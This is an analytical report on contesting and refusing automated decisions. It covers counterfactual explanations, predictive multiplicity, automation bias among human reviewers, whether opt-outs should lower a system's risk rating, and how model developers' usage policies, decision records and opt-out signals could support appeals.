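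- what kind of evidence could change the decision, and how and when to submit it.

The facts given to an affected person need to include the recorded values, because a general category can hide an error. Someone told only that they have "insufficient income" can't tell whether their income is too low or a digit was left out when their payslip was entered. If they were told "we recorded your monthly income as €320", they would notice the missing digit immediately.

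### A true explanation and a hidden mistake

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in someone's details that would have produced a different decision, such as "you would have been approved with an income of X". It is popular because it is easy to understand, and a lender can generate it without revealing how the model works.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of Aisha, a first-time buyer whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records show too much debt for her income. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank approves applicants whose debt payments are at most 40% of their income. Aisha earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,500 towards her debts, a ratio of 30%, so the bank should approve her. But its file still includes payments of $1,000 a month on a car loan that she has paid off. This raises her recorded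 ratio to 50%, so the bank refuses her.

The bank tells Aisha that she would have been approved with a monthly income of $6,250. This is true, because her recorded payments of $2,500 are exactly 40% of $6,250. It also works as guidance for recourse, since earning $1,250 more each month would get her the mortgage. But the explanation leaves out the car loan, so Aisha could spend a year looking for a better-paid job when she already meets the 40% limit.

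The bank could just as truthfully have told Aisha that she would have been approved with debt payments of $2,000. She knows she pays only $1,500, so she would have seen at once that the record was wrong. A counterfactual exposes an error in the data only if it happens to involve the incorrect detail and the person knows the correct value. If Aisha knew the 40% rule, she could work backwards from $6,250 to the recorded debt payments of $2,500, but most scoring models are too complicated for that.

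Huang and Grote recommend a more direct check, in which the bank asks applicants to confirm their records and runs the application again if anything was wrong. The bank should also show applicants any figures it calculates from those records, such as Aisha's 50% ratio, because a faulty formula could produce a wrong figure from correct records, as Equifax's software did when it used the wrong date.

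### How much evidence should an appeal need?

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations cannot justify reversing a decision, even when they reveal something odd about the model. Suppose an explanation indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, when most people would expect the opposite. If they are right, the model is wrong about someone with similar details, but it may still be right about the applicant. Most models make some mistakes, so a lender could acknowledge the oddity and reasonably keep its decision.

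Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of this claim for three well-known methods: counterfactual explanations; LIME, which estimates whether each detail pushes the result up or down among similar cases; and Anchors, which looks for a set of details that is almost enough on its own to determine the result. People compare the output with their own rules of thumb, such as "similar applicants should get the same answer". Those rules can also be mistaken. For example, applicants aged 17 and 18 may be nearly identical, but only the older one can legally sign the loan.

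Stronger grounds for reversal include incorrect data and evidence from outside the file. Freiesleben and colleagues add a less familiar one, *predictive multiplicity*, where equally good models disagree about the same person.

Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, including the random numbers with which training starts. Suppose a lender repeats the training 100 times, varying only such choices, and gets 100 models of about equal accuracy. For one applicant, 70 of them refuse the loan and 30 approve it. The applicant's true probability of repayment supports only one of these answers. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general, if *q* is the share of models that approve,

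probability of error ≥ min(*q*, 1 − *q*)

This bound describes the chance of error before the lender picks a model, so it does not prove that a particular refusal was wrong. It also assumes that the data are accurate, and a lender may have a good reason to prefer one model to the others. But if the models split 51 to 49, the applicant's result depended largely on an arbitrary choice of model, which is a good reason for a human to examine the case.

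Huang and Grote set a lower bar, calling a decision contestable if the person can get enough information to start a review, even if overturning the decision would take stronger evidence. A single counterfactual can be enough. An applicant who learns "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" has strong grounds to demand a review, even if the employer hasn't investigated yet.

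That particular counterfactual is hard to obtain, because the employer could instead truthfully tell the applicant that another year of experience would have led to an interview. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for choosing whichever true explanation suits the decision maker.

Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Checking every combination takes three tests for two characteristics, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

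Huang and Grote would let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and the system. They discuss Kyle Behm, whose low scores on personality tests led employers to reject him for service jobs. Behm had bipolar disorder and may not have realised it was relevant to the tests. A case worker who knew his history could have suggested asking whether a better test score would have changed the result. The limit on questions protects privacy, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer other people's data.

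The two papers disagree mainly because they cover different kinds of dispute. Freiesleben and colleagues consider a decision maker that wants to follow its own standards and needs convincing evidence that it has not. Huang and Grote expect the decision maker to resist, since admitting an error can bring legal liability or a loss of trust. They also treat discrimination as a central case, while Freiesleben and colleagues set it aside, though they accept it as a valid ground for contesting a decision.

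The two papers agree more in their practical advice than in their definitions. Both recommend letting people check their data and test alternative inputs, and both warn against relying on one explanation. An appeal process can use both standards of evidence, the lower to open a review and the higher to reverse the decision. Requiring proof at the start would exclude people who need the review to get that proof. Neither paper tests its proposals on real appeals, so it is unclear how many mistakes people would find with, say, ten questions.

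### What people say they would need

Yurrita and colleagues asked people who might face an automated accusation what they would need to contest it. In July and August 2023 they interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. Seven had low knowledge of AI, seven medium and seven high. Each read an invented letter from their city that accused them of illegally renting their home to tourists, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750, and gave a phone number for objections.

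The participants then read an information sheet about a risk-scoring system that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed. It listed how much each detail had added to the risk score, including 3.87 for the street code and 2.5 for whether the report was anonymous. Such figures may explain a high score, but they aren't evidence that anyone broke the rules. All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the sheet did not satisfy them. One said "Don't give me these numbers" and asked for concrete reasoning.

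What participants wanted next depended on the kind of mistake. Someone with a licence could send a copy. Someone who had never rented out their home would have to prove that they hadn't, and only then did some participants begin to question the system itself. Those who knew little about AI mostly did not want to know how the system worked, because they could not see how to use the information. Those who knew more asked about the data, and those with experience in AI fairness also wanted to examine the model and how it was developed. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to suit everyone.

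Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, who could listen and deal with unusual circumstances. Many wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They thought people could challenge the system itself more effectively as a group. Many resented having to prove their innocence. One suggested that officials should discuss the case with the person before sending any warning, which could catch some mistakes without an appeal.

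All 21 participants had degrees, and 16 of them had their rental property in the Netherlands or Spain. They reacted to an imaginary accusation, and a few said they would not normally have read the information sheet. The interviews show what well-educated people expect to need, but not which of these measures would correct the most mistakes.

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and her co-authors asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who carried out the review, how it worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick answer. But a process with all three qualities can still leave mistakes in place if the reviewer usually agrees with the system.

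### Do human reviewers notice when the system is wrong?

People often accept a computer's advice even when they have evidence against it, a tendency that psychologists call *automation bias*. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) draws on research into this bias to criticize 41 such policies. Green argued that they require oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot provide reliably, and so may make a faulty system seem acceptable. He would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, before the public decides whether to approve its use.

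In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Each professional saw only individual cases, which seldom reveal discrimination.

Reviewers can catch more mistakes when they have information that conflicts with the system's output. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a US child-protection hotline where a technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account, which could reveal that a score did not fit the case.

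*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions, in which reviewers saw one of two equally defensible scores for an applicant. Which score they saw made little difference to who got in. Such differences between defensible scores, known as predictive multiplicity, therefore need not affect final decisions if the people making them also use essays, recommendation letters and other evidence. But the reviewers may have given the score little weight. Since both scores were defensible, the experiment could not show whether reviewers would have noticed a wrong one.

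Whether people improve on a system also depends on how good they are at the task without it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than that when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI was the stronger performer. A reviewer who sees only the system's inputs may therefore make an accurate system worse.

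An appeal can give the reviewer an advantage over the system, because the affected person can supply facts that were not in the file. In Australia's benefits system, for example, officials found many mistakes by speaking to job seekers. This access to new facts is an important difference between an appeal and the routine oversight that Green criticises.

Reviewers also need to be able to tell wrong decisions from right ones. The overturn rate does not measure this ability. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and 300 of them received wrong decisions. A reviewer who judges every appeal correctly overturns those 300 decisions. A reviewer who overturns 30% at random also overturns about 300, but on average corrects only 90 mistakes and reverses 210 correct decisions.

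Organisations can make it easier for reviewers to judge independently. Reviewers have a reason to agree with the system if they must write a report each time they overrule it but can confirm its decision with one click. Yurrita and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing functions", procedures that make people think before they accept a machine's advice. In the detour case, the reviewer could compare the driver's route with the city's record of the road closure and write down a conclusion before seeing the fraud score.

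## Does counting an opt-out shift the burden onto affected people?

A regulator might give an AI system a lower risk rating because people can opt out of it or appeal its decisions. If the lower rating allows the deployer to do less to prevent mistakes, the burden of protection shifts onto those people. A real chance to avoid harm does protect some people, and deployers may have less reason to offer one if it doesn't lower their rating. But people with little time or knowledge are less likely to use it, and some harms reach people who have nothing to opt out of.

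### When a chance to avoid harm weakens a complaint

In *The Significance of Choice*, lectures published in 1988, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks why having a choice affects what people can later complain about. He starts with people's reasons for wanting a choice. A choice may help them get what they want, as when a diner orders from a menu, or express something about them, as when someone picks a present for a spouse. Losing a choice that other adults have may also imply that they are not competent to make it. These reasons depend on the conditions under which people choose. For example, a diner who cannot read the menu may eat better if a friend orders.

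Scanlon then imagines town officials who must move hazardous waste before it seeps into the water supply. Digging it up will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people. The officials choose a remote disposal site, build fences, wet the waste down, cover the trucks and warn residents to stay indoors. Two people still suffer lung damage. One never heard the warnings and went for his usual walk, while the other heard them and climbed the fence to watch.

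Scanlon thinks the climber's complaint is weak because the officials, along with taking other precautions, had given her a good opportunity to stay safe. He rejects what he calls the Forfeiture View, which many people would hold, that she gave up her right to complain when she chose to take the risk. Someone who heard the warning and forgot it would have an equally weak complaint, although he never decided to take a risk. The walker had less protection, because what happened to him did not depend on any choice he knew about, but the officials may still have done all that anyone could reasonably ask.

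Suppose a lender clearly tells every applicant that software will assess them, and offers the alternative of a loan officer who decides just as quickly and fairly. An applicant who ignores the offer has a weaker complaint about the use of software than one who never saw it. If the notice is hard to find, or the loan officer takes three months, the offer doesn't weaken the complaint. Scanlon thinks people can reasonably reject institutions that make them live with choices made "under extremely unfavorable conditions which could be improved without great cost to others".

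A warning may also be too little protection for what is at stake. *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (Scanlon, 2013) discusses a computer user who clicks "Agree" without reading the terms. The click can bind the user to what they should reasonably have understood, but not to a hidden clause giving away half their income. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency could not use a tick-box deep in a long form to justify automating a decision about someone's only income.

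Scanlon's account assesses the complaints people can make, rather than the harm that a risk rating is meant to measure. If nobody uses the lender's excellent alternative, the software wrongly refuses just as many applicants, even though their complaints may be weak. The officials in his example had also taken other precautions, and he holds that a person's choice can justify an outcome only when such safeguards exist. His argument therefore gives little support to replacing other safeguards with an opt-out.

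### People who will predictably not protect themselves

In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (2007), Voorhoeve cites studies in which people tended to prioritize reducing harms that victims could not avoid. This supports giving some weight to avoidability. But he also describes a case in which reducing the hazard is better than informing everyone about it.

The officials can afford only one of two policies. If they warn everybody, one curious person will visit the site anyway and develop a severe, incurable lung disease. If they cover the waste during removal, exposure will cause only a week's cough, but they will have less money for warnings, and one uninformed walker will fall ill. The Forfeiture View implies that they should warn everybody, because only the walker could complain. Voorhoeve would cover the waste, since people have a claim to some protection against their own bad choices.

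A deployer with a limited budget faces a similar decision. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 creditworthy applicants, while its loan officers would refuse 40. If better notices lead 10% of these applicants to choose a loan officer, the expected number of wrong refusals falls from 100 to 94. Spending the same money to halve the software's error rate would reduce the number to 50, and applicants who never read a notice would benefit too.

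In *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, Stemplowska questions whether a warning protects people who will predictably ignore it, and compares it to a vaccine that fails in 5% of people. If nobody can know in advance whom the vaccine will fail, Scanlon would say that offering it to everyone protects everyone. But if doctors know which 5% it cannot help, giving it to those people does nothing for them. Stemplowska argues that warnings are often like the second case, because we can often tell who will ignore them.

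The same can be true of appeals. If an agency's records showed that claimants with severe depression almost never challenge a decision, the agency could not claim that its appeal process protects them as well as it protects other claimants. It would need a safeguard that does not depend on their initiative, such as speaking to them before it stops a payment.

### Explanations and help

People also need to understand a decision to respond to it well. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanations on *informed self-advocacy*, people's ability to represent their interests to decision makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. Self-advocacy includes having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and getting mistakes corrected. Planning roughly corresponds to recourse, and correction to contestability.

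Vredenburgh thinks this interest is especially strong in institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, including private ones that control goods too important to give up. Decision makers there should explain the rules, the reasons for them, and what people generally need to do to satisfy them. They don't have to describe every calculation in a complex model.

Vredenburgh does not expect people to manage alone, even with an explanation. Kyle Behm, the job applicant mentioned earlier, learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, then filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have done so without such a father. She therefore argues that people should have access to free experts and advocates, who could also notice patterns across many cases. She adds that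 it is sometimes better to make institutions fairer in ways that reduce the need for self-advocacy.

Other philosophers doubt that these arguments establish a general right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what matters. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right. Cordasco and Véliz argue that some decisions require people to work out the right criteria as they go, so demanding reliable and checkable explanations would make those decisions less accurate. They would instead base any duty to give detailed explanations on legality, fairness and trust.

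An explanation may also leave people without the evidence they need. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) examined legal cases about algorithmic decisions and found that access to evidence was strongly associated with success. Problems with access to evidence accounted for 74% of the cases, while not knowing the reason for the decision accounted for only 7%. The 7% figure probably understates how often missing explanations matter, because people who do not know why a decision went against them are less likely to reach court.

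### Why safety engineers prefer other measures

Safety engineers generally prefer measures that work without action by the person at risk. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from the CDC, the US public-health agency, ranks workplace protections in five levels. The table gives a possible equivalent of each level for a system that decides benefit claims.

| Level, most preferred first | Workplace example | Possible equivalent for benefit claims |
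|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Do not automate the decision |
| Substitution | Use a safer ink | Use a simpler system with fewer errors |
| Engineering controls | Install a barrier or ventilation | Block any cut until an official has spoken to the claimant |
| Administrative controls | Train staff and rotate jobs | Train officials to question the system's output |
| Personal protective equipment | Issue respirators | Let claimants opt out or appeal |

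Protective equipment comes last because it works only when workers use it correctly and consistently. The agency says employers should not rely on it alone when other effective controls are available. Employers must still provide it while they develop better controls, or when those controls don't reduce the danger enough. An opt-out could likewise protect people while a deployer repairs a faulty system, without becoming a reason to postpone the repair.

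*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar ranking from international standards, which puts safe design first, then guards, then information for users. It tries to order protections for advanced AI models the same way, starting with the training data and the model. Under this ranking, a notice to applicants about an opt-out would count as information for users, the least effective kind of protection.

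Unlike a respirator, an appeal can reveal a fault that the deployer could then fix for everyone, although Australia's Robodebt scheme showed that the deployer may not do so. The machinery standard described earlier gives credit for avoidability, but it still requires a safety control even where a worker can pull away from a machine.

### How a credit could excuse a worse system

A fixed credit for opt-outs can make a more harmful system look safer. Suppose a regulator multiplies a hiring system's expected harm by 0.85 if applicants can opt out, borrowing the discount in Canada's impact assessment. System A has no opt-out and wrongly rejects 1,000 of 10,000 suitable applicants. System B has an opt-out but would wrongly reject 1,160 of them if nobody used it. The discount lowers B's figure to 986, so B gets the better rating.

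Suppose that 5% of B's applicants opt out and that human recruiters wrongly reject 8% of suitable people. Those 500 applicants receive 40 wrong rejections instead of the 58 expected from the software. B's total falls to 1,142, still 142 more than under System A. The opt-out reduced harm by about 1.6%, but the regulator credited it with 15%.

Supporters of counting opt-outs can reply that the regulator should credit an opt-out only for its measured effect. B would then receive a rating of 1,142 and lose the comparison. This rule removes the incentive to add an opt-out that nobody uses, but it requires reliable figures on take-up and on errors in both processes. The regulator would also have to consider that an employer may think less of people because of the process they chose.

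Even an accurate total does not show who benefits. If almost everyone who opts out has a lawyer or speaks the local language well, average exposure will fall while other people remain as exposed as before. A regulator could require results broken down by group, but estimates for small groups are uncertain and some deployers do not collect the necessary data.

A minimum standard that systems must meet without counting opt-outs would address this more directly. The regulator could first assess the system as if nobody refused or appealed, and approve it only if the remaining harm was acceptable for each group. It could then count opt-outs and appeals in a system's favor when comparing those that had passed. For an essential payment, the minimum might include a human check before any cut, whether or not the claimant asks for one.

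Deployers may object that they would have little reason to build a good appeal process if it could not help them pass. Lawmakers could address this by requiring the process separately, much as employers must provide protective equipment where other controls are not enough. This requirement would cost deployers more than a simple credit. But if the credit let them avoid that cost, affected people would bear the burden instead, through wrong decisions and the time spent correcting them.

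### Do applicants value appeals only for correcting errors?

People may want to refuse or appeal a decision for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested this with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each person made eight choices between two invented hiring systems. The study independently varied who decided, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether it offered an explanation, opt-out, appeal or independent bias audit.

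| Change to the system | Average increase in the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cut wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| Have a human make the final decision | 0.272 |
| Add an appeal to a human | 0.156 |
| Add an opt-out | 0.129 |
| Add a meaningful explanation | 0.128 |
| Add a bias audit | 0.068 |

Adding an appeal raised the probability of choosing a system by an average of 15.6 percentage points. Putting a human in charge of the decision had about the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

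The value applicants placed on an appeal barely changed with the error rate. Even allowing for statistical uncertainty, the change was within 0.03 in either direction. If applicants valued an appeal only because it corrects errors, they should have valued it more when errors were common. Suppose they expected appeals to correct half of all wrongful rejections. An appeal would then reverse the rejections of 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at the lowest error rate and 15 at the highest. Applicants valued a 20-percentage-point cut in errors at 0.285, so the appeal should have been worth roughly 0.07 at the lowest rate and 0.21 at the highest.

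Applicants did not value the opt-out or the audit more at higher error rates either. The advantage of having a human decide was 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and 0.239 when it rejected 30%, but this fall was not significant in one of the statistical models. Applicants also slightly preferred a human who received AI suggestions to one who saw only the applications the AI had passed. That preference did not grow with the error rate, even though only the first arrangement lets a human notice good candidates whom the AI would reject.

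These results fit the idea that people value some control over a decision, or the respect that a hearing implies, as well as the right outcome. But Wang and colleagues could not establish what caused the results. Applicants may have assumed that an employer with an error-prone system would also handle appeals poorly. They may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate.

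The choices were hypothetical, and participants could not reject both systems. The descriptions presented each protection as placing no burden on applicants and omitted how well it worked, whereas real appeals take time and may fail. The participants came from an online survey platform and do not represent all job seekers. People may also choose differently when a job is at stake. In the field experiment in the Philippines described earlier, 78% of applicants who had a choice picked an AI interviewer. A human made the hiring decision there, so the two results are compatible if people care more about who decides than about who asks the questions.

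*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that decision makers have reasons to explain high-risk decisions whether or not explaining them improves the outcomes. It advises against systems that largely make the decision and leave people to check the output, but accepts opaque systems in supporting roles if people can still explain the decision.

Such reasons can justify offering an appeal, but they do not show that it makes a system safer. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged a process fairer when they had a chance to speak, even if they spoke too late to change the decision. An employer could therefore improve applicants' opinion of its hiring by offering an appeal that corrects no errors. A regulator that treated applicants' satisfaction as evidence of lower risk would reward the employer for doing this.

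### Harms that nobody can refuse

Some AI systems harm people who never deal with them. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of route-recommendation software that improves traffic across a city but diverts pedestrians away from shops in certain neighbourhoods. A shopkeeper who has never used the software could lose customers. The shopkeeper has no data to withdraw and no decision to appeal, so take-up and overturn rates would not measure the harm. To reduce it, the developer would have to consider the effect on neighbourhoods when designing the routes.

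Even people whom a system assesses cannot always avoid being judged by it by withholding their data, because the system can evaluate them using patterns in other people's data. Pymetrics, for example, trained its hiring models on how current employees played its games. An applicant who refused to let the company reuse their results would still have faced a standard derived from those employees.

Suppose a lender has repayment records for 1,000 people in one district, 120 of whom failed to repay, and so assigns anyone from that district a 12% risk. If a reliable borrower has their record deleted, the estimate becomes 120 out of 999, which is still about 12%. A newcomer who has never shared repayment data also gets the 12% estimate as soon as the lender learns their address. They could dispute a wrong address, but not their neighbours' missed payments.

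The district's residents could change the estimate only if many of them withdrew their records, and the lender might then treat the missing data as a bad sign. A rule against using addresses would protect all of them, unless the lender replaced the address with something closely related to it, such as where they shop.

Some researchers therefore propose that people make these choices together. *The Right to AI* (2025) observes that the rights to an explanation and to contest a decision mainly let individuals clarify or correct a system's output. It proposes a collective right to help decide the system's aims, how it uses data and how much risk is acceptable. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) suggests "consent assemblies", in which a group decides how data may be used instead of leaving each person to click "agree".

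Collective decisions have their own drawbacks. *From Clicks to Consensus* acknowledges that an assembly could override individual preferences, take a long time or be manipulated. It suggests that a neutral body such as a regulator should run the assemblies, and that individuals might keep a right to opt out of the result. An assembly could also leave out some of the people affected. If it included only people who use the route-recommendation software, it might approve the fastest routes without hearing from the shopkeepers who lose customers.

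## How could model developers make refusal and appeal possible?

A company that builds a general-purpose language model usually has no contact with the people its customers make decisions about. If a benefits agency uses the model to screen claims, often through a product built by a software vendor, the model developer doesn't know who the claimants are and can't restore a payment. But the developer can set conditions on how the agency uses the model, and it can build features that make refusal and appeal easier to offer.

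| Party | What it controls | What it usually cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model, its terms of use and documentation, and how long each version stays available | Contact claimants or change a decision |
| Software vendor | The model's instructions, the screens that staff see, and what the system records | Hire reviewers or change the eligibility rules |
| Benefits agency | Notices, staff, appeals and the final decision | Inspect or retrain a model that it rents |

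### Terms of use for high-stakes decisions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets requirements for eleven high-risk areas, including employment, credit and public benefits. Before a customer acts on the model's recommendation about someone, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The customer must also tell the affected person that AI produced the recommendation. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, the current version took effect on 12 November 2026. In 2025 Anthropic limited these requirements to consumer-facing output, which may have left out much of the screening that employers and agencies do internally.

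OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans automated decisions made "without human supervision" that seriously harm people's rights in similar areas. Supervision could mean less than review, since a manager who checks weekly totals supervises a system without looking at any individual decision.

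| Company | Human role | Must the customer tell the affected person about the AI? | Must the customer offer an opt-out or appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Qualified person reviews each recommendation | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Human review | No | No |
| Google | Human supervision | No | No |

The review that Anthropic requires, like California's check on automated dismissals, can protect people who would never appeal. But it gives them no right to add evidence, so the reviewer may see only the same file that led the model to a wrong result.

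Anthropic makes an exception for recommendations that are wholly favourable to the person, such as granting a benefit. Where the law allows, a customer may act on these without review. Granting a reduced amount does not qualify. The exception leaves staff more time to review the decisions that people would want to appeal.

Two other exceptions could leave people unprotected. The requirements do not cover cases where the model applies a fixed rule and "exercises no judgment about the individual". Robodebt's income averaging was a fixed rule, so a model that only carried out that calculation might not need a reviewer. Customers may also use the model to summarise files internally without these controls, although a summary that leaves out a doctor's letter could decide the outcome of a claim.

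### Why these terms are hard to enforce

Anthropic monitors how customers use its models and may warn, restrict or ban those it suspects of breaking the rules. OpenAI can also withdraw access. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated detection, human checks and restrictions for repeated violations. But a request to score a job applicant looks the same to the developer whether a recruiter studies the result or software acts on it immediately. To tell the difference, the developer would need evidence from the customer, such as how often reviewers change the model's recommendations.

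*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined the policies of 30 developers and concluded that the policies are difficult to enforce and that developers rarely explain how they enforce them. Twelve of the 30 developers had openly released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of their main model. Anyone can run such a model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see how they use it.

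Some developers now publish totals for bans and appeals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for the first half of 2026. Users appealed about 3.5% of bans and won about 11% of those appeals. The figures combine every kind of violation, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic has ever banned a customer for rejecting job applicants without human review.

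All three companies let customers appeal against restrictions on their accounts. The terms give no equivalent right to an applicant rejected by one of those customers. A developer could at least let affected people report a customer that ignored the review requirement, but they would need to know whose model the customer used, and Anthropic's disclosure rule doesn't require customers to tell them.

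### Instructions for reviewers

From January 2027, Colorado's law on automated decisions will require developers to give deployers instructions for monitoring a system and, where it applies, for human review. Developers will also have to tell deployers about the system's known limitations, the circumstances in which nobody should use it, the kinds of data used to train it, and significant updates.

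Useful instructions would tell staff how to check the output and where it is likely to be wrong. For a model that screens benefit claims, they could state how often it misreads handwritten letters, which languages it handles badly, and which documents the reviewer should open before looking at the recommendation. The agency would need to add its own eligibility rules, which the model developer may never have seen.

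The duty may not apply to the company that built the underlying model. It covers systems that a developer markets, configures or licenses for significant decisions, and it exempts someone whose component is used in such a system without their knowledge. The law also excludes general chat tools if nobody intends them for such decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use. A model developer may therefore have less to do if it bans these uses than if it permits and supports them. An agency that ignored the ban would probably still owe claimants a review, but might have no instructions for conducting one.

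### Records that allow someone to check a decision

Reviewers cannot find out what went wrong if nobody kept the information that the system used. For a language model, a complete *decision record* would contain:

- the documents and data about the person, as the model received them;
- the instructions given to the model, and any eligibility rules included in them;
- the exact model version and settings;
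- the model's full output;
- what the human reviewer saw, changed and decided, and when.

A claimant could use such a record to show that page three of a medical letter never reached the model. A vendor could search the records for other claims with missing pages and correct those too.

Rerunning the decision can also help, but language models often give different answers to the same question because they choose words partly at random. Developers can switch off this randomness. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked six small models to repeat 1,264 choices with the randomness removed, and they made the same choice every time. The researcher controlled those models, but a company that rents out a model may update or retire it before an appeal begins. The company would have to keep old versions available for at least as long as people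 can appeal.

Colorado will require developers and deployers to keep records for three years. The law mentions version identifiers and logs of changes, and people can ask which version assessed them. But it does not expressly require deployers to save each person's inputs and output, and the version number is of little use without them.

### Delays and handovers

A system can act more slowly when a mistake would do serious harm. For example, the vendor can give a model a command that proposes stopping a payment in 14 days, instead of one that stops it immediately. The software then notifies the claimant in writing and cancels the proposal if an official disagrees with it. The payment continues in the meantime, so a successful appeal prevents the harm instead of compensating for it.

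An agency may be able to restart a stopped payment in seconds, but the money may still arrive too late for someone to pay the rent on time. Developers should therefore judge whether an action is reversible by its effects on the person, not by whether the software can undo it.

People also need a way to leave an automated conversation. A developer could train its model to recognise requests such as "I want to speak to someone", stop asking questions, and pass the conversation to staff so that the person needn't start again. The vendor could prevent its software from going live until the agency has entered a working contact and opening hours. These measures won't help unless someone answers, and only the agency can hire staff to do that.

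### A refusal that software can read

People would find it easier to refuse automated decisions if their browser could do it for them. One precedent is Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends each website a signal not to sell or share the visitor's personal data.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations (Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS))* (2026) would require a business that sells or shares data to treat an opt-out preference signal as a valid opt-out, without demanding more information than it takes to send the signal. The business would also have to display whether it has processed the request. If a known customer later visited without the signal, the business could not treat that as consent.

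These rules cover the sale and sharing of data, not automated decisions. Applicants could use a similar signal to ask an employer or lender to have a person handle their application. The application software would read the signal, keep the application away from the model, and confirm that a person would handle it. Developers could agree on a common format so that the request stayed with the application as it moved between companies.

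A signal for human review would be harder to honour, because reading another 500 applications takes staff, while stopping the sale of data takes almost no effort. The signal can also fail to reach the right record. In one of the agency's examples, Caleb visits a website without logging in, so the business can apply his opt-out to his browser but not to his account. A bureau that scores people from old loan records may never receive a signal from their browsers. As with the choice of interviewer, the software should hide the signal from whoever makes the hiring decision.

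### Letting people choose which data to give

Developers can let people refuse to share some personal details without refusing the whole system. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Hailey Joren and colleagues, 2023) describes prediction systems that let people choose which details to provide and show them what they would gain by sharing them. The simplest version offers a choice between a general prediction and one that uses all the optional details. Another accepts any combination of details, and a third asks for them one at a time.

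To build such a system, the developer trains models for the combinations of data and tests each on the people who would use it. The developer then removes any request for data that doesn't improve the prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medical model is wrong for 20% of patients when it doesn't use their age group. Using age group lowers the error rate to 15% for younger patients but raises it to 21% for older ones. The system would show younger patients the five-point improvement and would not use age for older patients. A conventional model might use everyone's age because accuracy improved on average.

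Joren and colleagues tested the approach on clinical prediction tasks and found better performance for all the groups that provided personal data. The method suits medicine because patients generally want an accurate prediction. But a borrower with a poor repayment record may prefer an inaccurate one, and a lender may treat a missing answer as a bad sign. Even when both sides want accuracy, the gain is an average for a group, and an individual may get a worse prediction after sharing more.

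### A design framework applied to benefit claims

Developers can plan these measures together. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews 19 papers and identifies five features of systems that people can contest and six practices for building them. The table applies the features to a language model that reads claim forms and medical letters and recommends whether to pay.

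| Feature | In the benefits system |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | A second, independently run system checks each refusal and sends disagreements to an official |
| Interactive control over decisions | Officials can correct facts or override the recommendation, and claimants can add context |
| Explanations of system behaviour | The claimant sees the recorded facts, the eligibility rule, and why the agency thinks the decision is justified |
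| Human review and intervention requests | The claimant or a representative can discuss the case with someone who can change the result |
| Tools for scrutiny | Outsiders can see error rates, documentation, and a comparison with decisions made by officials |

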